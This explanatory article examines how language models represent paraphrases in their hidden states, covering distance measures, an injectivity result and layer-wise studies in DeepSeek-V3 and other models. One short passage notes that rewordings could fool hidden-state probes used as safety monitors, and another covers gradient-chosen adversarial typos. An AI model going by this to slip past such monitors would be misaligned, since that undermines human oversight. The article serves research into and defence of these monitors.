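# Do paraphrases share hidden states in language models, and how do adversarial inputs pull them apart?

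## Hidden states, paraphrases and adversarial inputs

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It first turns the text into vectors (long lists of numbers), then transforms them through a stack of layers. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states. Users don't see them, but anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can extract and study them.

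Human readers mostly look past wording to meaning, but it is less clear how language models process paraphrases. Two prompts with the same meaning may have similar hidden states at some layer, or their hidden states may differ at every layer and still lead to the same answer. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, and attackers sometimes choose them for that purpose. To interpret the evidence, one needs to know what a hidden state is and what it means for two of them to be close.

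### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary. Common English words usually have their own token, so the prompt "We must carefully observe the rules" probably becomes six tokens. The tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces, and not always where a person would. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "unhappiness", which the tokeniser of a small Microsoft model may split into "unh", "app" and "iness".

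The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and uses that row as the starting vector for the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the table has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

After that come the layers. Each contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, with h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l:

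h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + feedforward(i, l)

The attention block brings in information from other positions. It computes a "query" vector from position i and a "key" vector from position i and each earlier position. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get scores, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to add a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the vector at position i. The feed-forward block then works on position i alone. In the example, attention can carry information from "must" to "rules" but not the other way, because "rules" comes later.

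Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and point out that it is the starting embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the architecture doesn't force a word's identity to fade as the model builds up a meaning around it.

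To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last position's final vector, h(n, L), by an output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model uses the last position because only that position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes.

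DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so a six-token prompt produces 366 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. The model predicts the next token directly from only one of those states. Researchers more often examine the internals of smaller models. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) examines four models, including Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per state.

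### Why two wordings start out different

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care". Before the first layer, these two prompts share very little except the embedding matrix rows for "must" and "rules". The word "the" probably has a different token in each prompt, since the paraphrase capitalizes it and has no space before it. Vocabularies often hold several tokens for what a reader would consider one word, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes pairs that differ only in a leading space.

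Models represent word order in one of two ways. Some add a vector that encodes the token's position to its embedding, and the sum is the starting vector. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which leaves the starting vector unchanged and acts inside attention. It rotates each pair of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. *Translution* (2025) sets out this formulation, with the token embedding alone as input. Under rotary encoding, "rules" therefore has the same starting vector whether it is the sixth word of the original or the second word of the paraphrase. The two vectors separate in the first layer, when attention mixes in information from different neighbouring words.

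The two "rules" vectors also have unequal context, so comparing them would mean comparing a whole sentence with a two-word fragment. In the original, "rules" comes last, so its vector can draw on the whole sentence. In the paraphrase, only "The" comes before it, and no layer can bring "must be followed" into that position.

For this reason researchers compare sentence vectors, each of which represents a whole text at one layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual kinds as the hidden state of the last token and the mean of the hidden states over all tokens. Acevedo and colleagues also concatenate the hidden states of the last few tokens into one long vector. The choice affects what information the vector contains. At layer zero, the last-token vector contains only the final word, which is "rules" in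 one sentence and "care" in the other. The mean at layer zero contains all the words, but under rotary encoding it does not encode their order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same mean.

A misspelling can do as much damage as rewording. A tokeniser splits "obsevre" into whatever tokens fit the string, without recognising it as a misspelling of "observe". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows the effect on "development", which is normally a single token. Without the "p", it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment", so the model starts from three unfamiliar pieces instead of one familiar word. Every later token also shifts two positions later, which changes its distance from everything before the misspelling.

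### Same meaning and same words

A paraphrase, as commonly defined, has the same meaning as another text but different wording. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition is universally accepted and that many authors settle for approximately the same meaning. The pair "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" shows why, since the second sentence omits who must follow the rules. Replacing "observe" with "follow" also works only because the object is "rules". In "We must carefully observe the stars", the same substitution would change the meaning.

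Lexical overlap is the share of words or tokens that two texts have in common. Texts with the same meaning can have no overlap. For example, Godoy Ortiz treats "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" as two expressions of one property. A lexical distractor is a text that shares most of its words with another text but has a different meaning. Replacing one verb is enough to make one.

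| Sentence | Relation to the original | Shared words, out of all distinct words in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | original | – |
| The rules must be followed with care | paraphrase | 3 of 10 |
| We must carefully rewrite the rules | lexical distractor | 5 of 7 |
| We must carefully obsevre the rules | misspelt version | 5 of 7 |
| A clever fox hid behind a bush | unrelated | 0 of 12 |

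The distractor and the misspelt version differ from the original by the same number of words, although one calls for changing the rules and the other for obeying them. The paraphrase differs by more words than either.

### Three claims about closeness

"Paraphrases have similar hidden states" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

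The weakest claim is that paraphrases are closer to each other than to unrelated texts. In the example, the original should be nearer to the sentence about following the rules than to the one about the fox. This test is easy to pass because the first two sentences share words and a subject, so even a model that doesn't represent obligation could place them close together. The usual baseline is a set of randomly paired sentences.

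A harder claim is that paraphrases are closer than texts that share their words. Rizwan and colleagues make this precise with triplets of an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a lexical distractor d. A layer passes on a given triplet only if the distance from a to p is smaller than both the distance from a to d and the distance from p to d. (What "distance" should mean for such vectors is a question in its own right.)

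Word overlap gives the distractor a large advantage over the paraphrase. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We must carefully rewrite the rules" open with the same three words, and since no position can draw on later ones, the hidden states at those three positions are identical at every layer. They make up half the terms in each sentence's mean hidden state. The last token is also the same, so the two last-token vectors are identical at layer zero. The paraphrase can end up closer to the original only if later layers overcome the effect of this overlap. Grammar can also be a confounder. Acevedo and colleagues match the original with sentences such as "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but nothing to do with rules.

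The third claim is that paraphrases are close enough for the model to give the same output. A comparison with other texts no longer helps, because the output depends on how the rest of the model uses the remaining difference. At the last layer, leaving aside a final rescaling, the logits are the hidden state times the output matrix, so the difference between two prompts' logits is the difference between their hidden states times that matrix. A tiny difference can therefore flip the answer if it lies in a direction that the matrix weights heavily, although even a large difference leaves the logits unchanged if the matrix maps it to zero.

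Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates, and the model answered "yes" when the second was positive and "no" when it was negative. The states (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) differ in direction by only about one degree but produce opposite answers, while (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1) point in nearly opposite directions and produce the same answer. Real models have thousands of coordinates, and states at earlier layers pass through many more non-linear steps before the output, but closeness is still neither sufficient nor necessary for the same output. A direct test requires an intervention, such as putting the hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

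This is also why some researchers look at the direction in which an edit moves a hidden state as well as the distance. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) subtract the vector of an anchor sentence from the vectors of its edited versions, which gives one set of displacements for edits that preserve meaning and another for edits that change it. On this view, a paraphrase may move the state a fair distance without harm if it moves along directions that encode wording and style.

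The third claim has a behavioural counterpart that can be tested without looking at hidden states, by rewording the text and checking whether the result stays the same. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses such a requirement, "paraphrase invariance", for the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and says it is not totally clear how far current models meet it. A model could pass this test even if the second claim is false at most of its layers.

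### Paraphrases, surface edits and adversarial inputs

A natural paraphrase changes the words or sentence structure, as a person might when restating something. A surface edit keeps the meaning and changes only the spelling, spacing, punctuation, tokenisation or template (the fixed text that a chat program wraps around a user's message). Examples are misspelling "observe" as "obsevre" and adding a line break to the end of a prompt. In DeepSeek-V3, the added line break can replace the last token, because the tokeniser has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break. Replacing that token changes the starting point of the vector that yields the prediction.

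The border between the two kinds is partly a matter of convention. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) lists changes of punctuation and format among the types of paraphrase. The kind of edit is also not enough to tell whether it is harmless. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) gives two examples of a changed word ending, only one of which preserves the sentence's meaning.

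An input is adversarial if a person or a program selected or optimised it to make the model fail. It may be a paraphrase, a surface edit, or a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. For example, "obsevre" is a surface edit when a typist writes it by accident, but it is also an adversarial input when a program tries every possible typo in the sentence and keeps this one because it flips the model's answer. *Adv-BERT* (2020), an early study of misspellings, compares these two cases. It places typos in random words in one condition. In the other, it chooses the words using gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to each word.

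An average over random typos or ordinary rewordings estimates how well a model will perform for a typical user. A worst-case search tests whether someone looking for a failure could find one, and it may discard thousands of harmless variants before finding it. A model can therefore do well on average and still do poorly under a worst-case search.

### Who relies on hidden states

Search engines and text-clustering tools use language models to turn documents into vectors and treat nearby vectors as similar content. If shared words place vectors close together regardless of meaning, a search engine can return a memo about rewriting the rules to someone who asked how to follow them.

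Safety researchers train probes, small classifiers that try to detect a property of a text from a model's hidden states, and some would like to use them to monitor for dangerous requests. Such a monitor has to flag harmful requests even when they are worded in ways its training data didn't include. It also has to ignore harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" If an attacker can reword a request freely, the monitor has to work even on the wordings most likely to fool it.

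Model editing changes a few weights in order to alter one fact. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should give the new location however the question is worded, and its answer about the tower's height should stay the same. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, for example to make its answers more honest. The vector is often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, which works as intended only if the groups differ more in the property of interest than in phrasing. Godoy Ortiz observes that steering and safety-relevant anomaly detection both act on the geometry of hidden states, but that research has concentrated on finding directions, with little work on how different wordings of one meaning spread out around them.

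All of this work requires access to a model's weights. Researchers outside the companies that build the largest systems have that access only when developers publish the weights, and many of the models they study have just a few billion parameters.

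## What "near" means for two hidden states

Different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for the last position's vector after the last layer, which a decoder-only transformer uses to predict the next token. They showed that, with probability one, the model is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same vector. Paraphrases therefore don't have exactly the same hidden state. Their states can still be close, but whether they are depends a great deal on how one measures distance.

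### Why two prompts don't collide

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Its components are real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Softmax and common activation functions such as GELU meet this condition. The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

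For the proof, take two different prompts, s and s′, and write θ for all the model's weights and r for the final state at the last token. The squared distance between the two final states is a function of the weights:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide wherever g is zero. Because every component is real-analytic, g is too, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. A random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in such a set, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line of zero width.

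We still have to show that g isn't zero everywhere, which requires only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the layers, so that the last state is little more than an embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only in earlier tokens, we can set an attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the last position.

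The weights still miss the collision set after any finite number of training steps. Apart from a measure-zero set of exceptions, a gradient step stretches and bends regions of weight space but can't flatten them to zero volume, so the weights keep a continuous distribution. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The proof treats weights and states as exact real numbers, while computers round them. It also covers gradient descent, including on small batches, whereas developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models too. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs (about 5 billion). They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each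 other, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end.

They then took the ten prompts with the smallest distances and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 34 billion pairs per prompt, or more than 343 billion in total. Again they found no collisions in Gemma or GPT-2 Small. Compressing the weights of several larger models to four or eight bits didn't produce any either.

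A further experiment recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, using the states at all positions in one layer. An algorithm tried candidate tokens one position at a time and kept the token whose state matched. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, without error. The hidden states therefore still contain a prompt's exact wording, even after the model has processed its meaning.

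The theorem sets no minimum distance between two hidden states. It applies equally to "We must carefully observe the rules" paired with its paraphrase and to the same sentence paired with the one about the fox, so we can't use it to determine which pair is closer.

### Four measures and a worked example

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

d(x, y) = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

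Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the vectors by their lengths, or norms, so that only the angle between them counts:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the Euclidean distance equals √(2 − 2cos), so both measures rank pairs from nearest to farthest in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the vectors' lengths vary.

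Centred cosine first subtracts m, the average vector of many texts at the same layer:

centred cos(x, y) = cos(x − m, y − m)

Suppose hidden states had just three coordinates. Let a = (10, 2, 0) and b = (10, 1.5, 0.5) be the states of two paraphrases, and c = (10, −2, 0) the state of an unrelated sentence. The average state over a large sample of sentences is (10, 0, 0).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Centred cosine | Euclidean distance with all vectors multiplied by 5 |
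|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (paraphrases) | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.949 | 3.54 |
| a and c (unrelated) | 4.00 | 0.923 | −1 | 20.00 |

The cosine of 0.923 is high because of the first coordinate, which is the same for every sentence. Without that shared part, a and c become (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), which point in opposite directions. This means only that the two sentences lie on opposite sides of the average, not that they have opposite meanings.

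Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the vector subtracted from both states cancels in their difference. Multiplying every vector by 5 multiplies the distances by 5 and doesn't change the cosines. But the centred cosine depends on which texts are included in the average. Averaging only a, b and c would lower the paraphrases' centred cosine from 0.949 to 0.908.

Neighbour-rank similarity, which Acevedo and colleagues use in their study of paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, compares two whole sets of sentences. Put N original sentences in set A and their paraphrases, in the same order, in set B. For each original, find its nearest neighbour in A. Then look up how near the paraphrases of those two sentences are in B. The rank is 1 if the second is also the first's nearest neighbour there, 2 if one other sentence is nearer, and so on. Repeat this from B to A, and combine the ranks:

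similarity = 1 − (sum of ranks from A to B + sum of ranks from B to A) / N²

If the layouts of the two sets are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2, so each sum is about N²/2 and the similarity is about 0. If all the nearest neighbours match, every rank is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 2/N, or 0.999 for 2,000 sentences. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the pairs as a check, the similarity was about 0 at every layer.

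The measure uses only distances between sentences in the same set, so it never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. If turning active sentences into passive ones shifted every vector by the same amount in the same direction, the ranks wouldn't change, even if the shift were large. (Acevedo and colleagues scale vectors to length 1 before taking distances, so a shared shift can have some effect in their version.) A high score means that the originals and the paraphrases have similar neighbours, but each paraphrase may still be far from its original.

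### Longer vectors are farther apart

Something similar to the table's last column happens in real models. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports distances between pairs of prompts at successive layers. Raw Euclidean distance generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens, mostly because all the vectors got longer. Centred cosine distance instead revealed differences in topic and meaning.

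Norms can grow like this because each layer adds its output to the running vector. If two vectors double in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also doubles, even though they encode no new difference between the prompts.

In the collision tests, the smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B grew more than 600-fold from the first layer to the last. Some of that may be norm growth, which anyone claiming that models disperse paraphrases with depth has to rule out first. The last-layer minimum was 9.020 in Phi-4-mini and 0.620 in Llama, but this doesn't mean that Phi separates prompts better, since each model has its own scale.

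### Directions that all texts share

Cosine ignores the length of vectors, but it is still affected by any direction they share. Hidden states in most transformers are anisotropic: they spread unevenly and often crowd into a narrow cone. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of inputs in three models for program code. Even at the layer where vectors were most spread out, the average was 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder. A cosine of 0.95 between two texts would therefore be well above the average for random pairs in CodeLlama but almost equal to it in StarEncoder.

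Subtracting the average vector removes what all the texts have in common. It doesn't remove directions along which the texts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the comparison, such as the language of a sentence. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz removes these as well. After centring, the method finds the direction v₁ along which sentence vectors vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Removing the first k of them from a vector x gives

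x₍ₖ₎ = (x − m) − Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ((x − m)·vⱼ) vⱼ

The test set has 1,200 sentences in five languages, which express 40 properties from 10 domains. Godoy Ortiz counted the layers at which the average cosine was highest for pairs of sentences expressing the same property, lower for pairs about different properties in one domain ("The object is hot" and "The object is cold"), and lowest for pairs from different domains. This order had to hold whether or not the two sentences were in the same language.

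| Model | Layers, including the embeddings | Layers in order, raw | 1 to 3 directions removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 17 |

Measured by raw cosine, these models would seem to barely order sentences by meaning. Centring alone wouldn't have corrected this, since no layer passed even after centring and removing three directions. The mix of languages probably makes the problem worse than it would be in an English-only set, because raw cosine grouped the sentences largely by language.

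The number of directions removed affects the result, and removing more isn't always better. In Gemma, 12 layers passed with four directions removed, 6 with six and 17 with ten. Still, the method helped in a practical task that compared a sentence in one language with 40 candidates in another. In the middle of Llama 3.2 3B, the nearest candidate expressed the same property as the sentence 22.5% of the time before removal and 60.8% after five directions were removed. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. In Gemma the gain was smaller, from 22.0% to 33.0%.

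Another way to handle dominant directions is to shrink them. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by λᵢ, the variance of the layer's vectors along that direction:

d_M(x, y)² = Σᵢ ((x − y)·vᵢ)² / λᵢ

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the variance is 4 along the second coordinate and 0.01 along the third. The Mahalanobis distance between the unrelated a and c is then 2, while the distance between the paraphrases a and b is 5. The small difference in the third coordinate is weighted heavily because sentences vary little along it.

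Godoy Ortiz found much the same reversal in all four models. By Mahalanobis distance, literal translations were always closest. But freely worded sentences about the same property were farther apart than sentences from different domains at 84% to 100% of layers when averaging over tokens. According to *Meaning Contracts*, differences in topic lie along high-variance directions, which this distance compresses, and differences in wording lie along low-variance directions, which it stretches.

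Some of the freely worded sentences are quite loose paraphrases, such as "You would burn yourself on it", which counts as another expression of "hot". In Llama, the average distance across languages was 9.57 for exact translations, 13.10 for sentences that express the same aspect of the property and 17.37 for those that express a different aspect. The strict reversal is also somewhat fragile. In 92 variations of the test, most of which estimated the variances on sentences other than those being compared, literal translations were always closest, but the full order held in only 41. Even so, whether paraphrases are closer than unrelated sentences can depend on which of two reasonable distances is used, even for the same vectors.

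### What cosine can miss

The same model output can come from hidden states in different coordinates. In the worked example, dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the corresponding weights in the output matrix by 10 leaves the logits unchanged. But a and c become (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and their cosine falls from 0.923 to −0.6. Training settles on one set of coordinates, and angles in those coordinates need not reflect what later computations use.

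Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, looked for such a mismatch in four BERT-family models. These models read text in both directions and put a special marker at the start, whose vector is meant to represent the whole text. For each sentence, Nastase and Merlo took the marker's vector, the average of the ordinary tokens' vectors and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between these vectors, then trained simple classifiers on each kind, using a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks.

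In Electra, the marker's vector and the average were almost at right angles, but classifiers did about equally well with either on grammar and meaning. On one task about gender agreement, the average scored 0.93 and the marker 0.88. In RoBERTa the two vectors were close together, yet on the same task the average scored 0.70 and the marker 0.34. Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to detect a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. The network still worked well in Electra, so the nearly perpendicular vectors encoded the structure in a similar way.

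A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two vectors share no information, and a high one is poor evidence that they are interchangeable. These results apply to paraphrases only by analogy, since they compare different vectors for the same sentence, and none of the four models is decoder-only. Nastase and Merlo also used raw cosine, so a constant offset between the kinds of vector could explain some of the low values.

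The distance between two hidden states can be defined to reflect their effect on the output. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) proposes measuring the length of a vector v as ‖Wv‖, where W is the output matrix. Applied to the difference between two hidden states, this gives the Euclidean distance between the logits they would produce if multiplied directly by W. But a state at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers first, and these may use a difference that W ignores. The measure also counts a change that adds the same amount to every logit, although softmax cancels it.

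### One vector for a whole sentence

All of these measures need one vector per text, and the choice of vector can change the measured similarity. For example, suppose one text has two tokens with the states (3, 1) and (1, 3), and another has the same states in reverse order. Mean pooling gives a cosine of 1 because the averages are identical, but using the last token's state gives 0.6.

For DeepSeek-V3, averaging hidden states over tokens seems to bring out meaning better than using the last token alone. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared English and Italian versions of sentences from novels, using one direction of the neighbour-rank calculation at a time. They dropped the last two tokens of each sentence, which were punctuation and would have made the states trivially alike. The last remaining token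 gave the weakest match between the languages. In deep layers, the match improved steadily as they averaged over more tokens.

This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, by which the last state identifies the whole prompt. A state can contain all the information about a prompt in a form that hardly affects which other states are near it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports a similar benefit from pooling over generated tokens, compared with using any single one.

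Averaging discards word order, which helps some comparisons and hurts others. In the later study of English paraphrases, Acevedo and colleagues found higher similarity after averaging the last three tokens than after concatenating them. For sentences that share only their grammar, concatenation gave the higher similarity, above 0.7 at every layer. With averaging, it fell but stayed above 0.4.

It would be too simple to conclude that averaging is always better for meaning. With a few dominant directions removed, Godoy Ortiz found the strict order at 21% of Pythia's layers under mean pooling and at none under last-token pooling. In Gemma, however, the share rose from 19% to at least 37% with the last token. (The number of directions removed differed slightly between the two conditions.)

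The layer where meaning seems strongest can depend on how researchers extract the vectors. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares hidden-state similarities between nouns with the associations that eight models show in their behaviour. With prompts that focus on a word's meaning, the match was best in early to middle layers. Averaging a word's states over many natural contexts moved the best match to later layers.

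Mean pooling has a further problem, which is that longer texts look more alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging preserves the shared vector, while the noise partly cancels, and more of it cancels in a longer text. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

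1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the ratio of the noise's expected squared length to the shared vector's squared length. If single tokens from unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.5, then ρ = 1. Averages over six tokens then have a cosine of 0.86 and averages over twelve tokens one of 0.92, although the texts still have nothing to do with each other.

Tokens in real sentences aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide, but the effect also appears in practice. In Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two token counts alone accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine among 442 English–French sentence pairs, and for 33% among 428 English–German pairs. Centring may not be enough to remove the effect. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* uses centring throughout, but the similarity between code and English still closely tracked the length of the code in both decoder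 models. English paraphrases usually differ less in length than translations do. But length can still bias a comparison between paraphrases and lexical distractors, because a distractor with one word replaced often has exactly the original's length, while a paraphrase often doesn't.

Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole matrices of token states without averaging them first. On the Mistral pairs, length explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA. But the method needs matching positions, which Mitra and Kumar took from tokens that occur in both texts, so for paraphrases it would compare only the shared words. The translations also averaged 0.9997 out of 1, which leaves almost no room to rank pairs by closeness. Their printed formula doesn't subtract an average, so one large shared vector could push any pair towards 1. Acevedo and colleagues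 prefer neighbour ranks because earlier work found that CKA gave very weak signals in spaces with many dimensions.

### What to compare paraphrases with

Similarity depends on the model, the layer, the pooling and the length of the texts, so a paraphrase score means little without scores for other pairs under the same conditions. Random pairs provide a lower baseline, and the simplest way to get them is to shuffle the paraphrases so that each original has the wrong partner. This keeps the same sentences, and so the same overall mix of lengths and styles. This baseline would have immediately shown the problem with the 0.94 in StarEncoder.

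Paraphrases are easily closer to each other than random pairs are, so a sound comparison also needs pairs that share a topic but differ in meaning. For example, comparing "The object is hot" with "The object is cold" tests whether the model represents anything more specific than the topic. The sentence about observing the rules could be paired with "Several regulations expired last year", which is on the same subject but shares almost no words with it.

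Acevedo and colleagues limited the influence of shared words by keeping only paraphrases whose word overlap with the original was below 0.65, but such paraphrases can still share more than half their words with the original. Triplet tests control for wording more strictly, because they compare each paraphrase with a lexical distractor such as "We must carefully rewrite the rules".

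## Comparisons of paraphrases and translations layer by layer

In the models studied so far, paraphrases start with dissimilar hidden states that become more alike in later layers, and they are usually most similar somewhere in the middle. Acevedo and colleagues give the fullest account. They compared sentences with their paraphrases and translations at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, then tried to remove the part of each hidden state that encodes meaning. Several other groups have compared only translations. A translation is an extreme form of rewording, since it replaces nearly every word and sometimes the alphabet.

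### Paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3

To separate meaning from grammar, Acevedo and colleagues needed pairs of sentences that share one but not the other. They had Google's Gemini write sentences to fit grammatical templates, such as pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun ("We must carefully observe the rules"). After dropping templates with fewer than five sentences, they had 2,098 sentences of six to ten words across 96 templates.

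ChatGPT then wrote a loose paraphrase of each sentence with a different structure, such as by making an active sentence passive or changing "carefully" to "with care". About 2,000 of these pairs were within the limit on word overlap. For the pairs that share only grammar, Gemini and ChatGPT gave each sentence a "syntax twin", a sentence that fits the same template but has an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Word overlap between twins averaged only 0.1.

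Language models also translated the originals into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. For each language, a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 translations, and the process was repeated until the whole sample was acceptable.

Acevedo and colleagues compared each set with the originals by neighbour rank, which gives random pairs a score of 0. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score clearly dropped again only at the last layer. Syntax twins scored high from the first layer onwards, with little change across layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly reflect the words and structure of the input, which differ between paraphrases, and that later layers combine those words into a meaning that is approximately the same for both. They had expected the similarity to fall earlier, because late layers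 prepare the next word, but the model seems to keep the meaning almost to the end.

Translations followed much the same curve in all six languages. They scored slightly higher than the English paraphrases, and Acevedo and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that they requested loose paraphrases with a new structure but mostly plain, faithful translations. An English paraphrase can therefore depart further from the original's meaning than a Turkish translation does.

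### Removing what a sentence shares with its translations

If a hidden state is roughly a sum of one vector for meaning and others for language, wording and grammar, then averaging a sentence's translations should preserve the first and partly cancel the rest. Acevedo and colleagues call this average the semantic centroid, T. It includes neither the English original nor its paraphrase. From the original's vector x, they removed the part that lies along T:

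x′ = x − (x·T / ‖T‖²) T

They did the same to the paraphrase, using the same T. Suppose the first of three coordinates encodes meaning and the other two encode wording. The original is (4, 1, 0) and its paraphrase is (4, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.94. If T is (2, 0, 0), removing each vector's component along T leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.

Subtracting T itself would be simpler, but it can create similarity that wasn't there. Suppose that at an early layer the original is (0, 1, 0) and the paraphrase is (0, 0, 1), so neither has any component along T. The formula leaves them unchanged. Subtracting T gives (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8 because both now contain −T. Acevedo and colleagues found this artificial rise in similarity when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both members of each pair.

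In DeepSeek-V3, removing the semantic centroid strongly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Any removal discards some information, so Acevedo and colleagues also tried removing the centroid of an unrelated sentence, which reduced the similarity less. Averaging translations in six languages instead of four made no significant difference, so adding more languages probably wouldn't have strengthened the effect.

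Acevedo and colleagues built syntactic centroids in the same way, by averaging sentences that fit one template. Meaning and grammar were only partly separable. Removing the semantic centroid from syntax twins hardly affected their similarity, and removing a mismatched centroid had a comparable effect. But removing the syntactic centroid from paraphrases lowered their similarity, especially in the central layers, although it stayed well above the random level. The researchers suggest that grammar includes information that can also affect meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

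Acevedo and colleagues measured the size of these effects with a retrieval test. For each original, they ranked all the paraphrases by centred cosine and checked whether the right one was in the top three. Guessing would succeed less than 0.2% of the time. The table gives the success rate at each model's best layer.

| Removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
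| The sentence's semantic centroid | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The sentence's syntactic centroid | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| A random syntactic centroid | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

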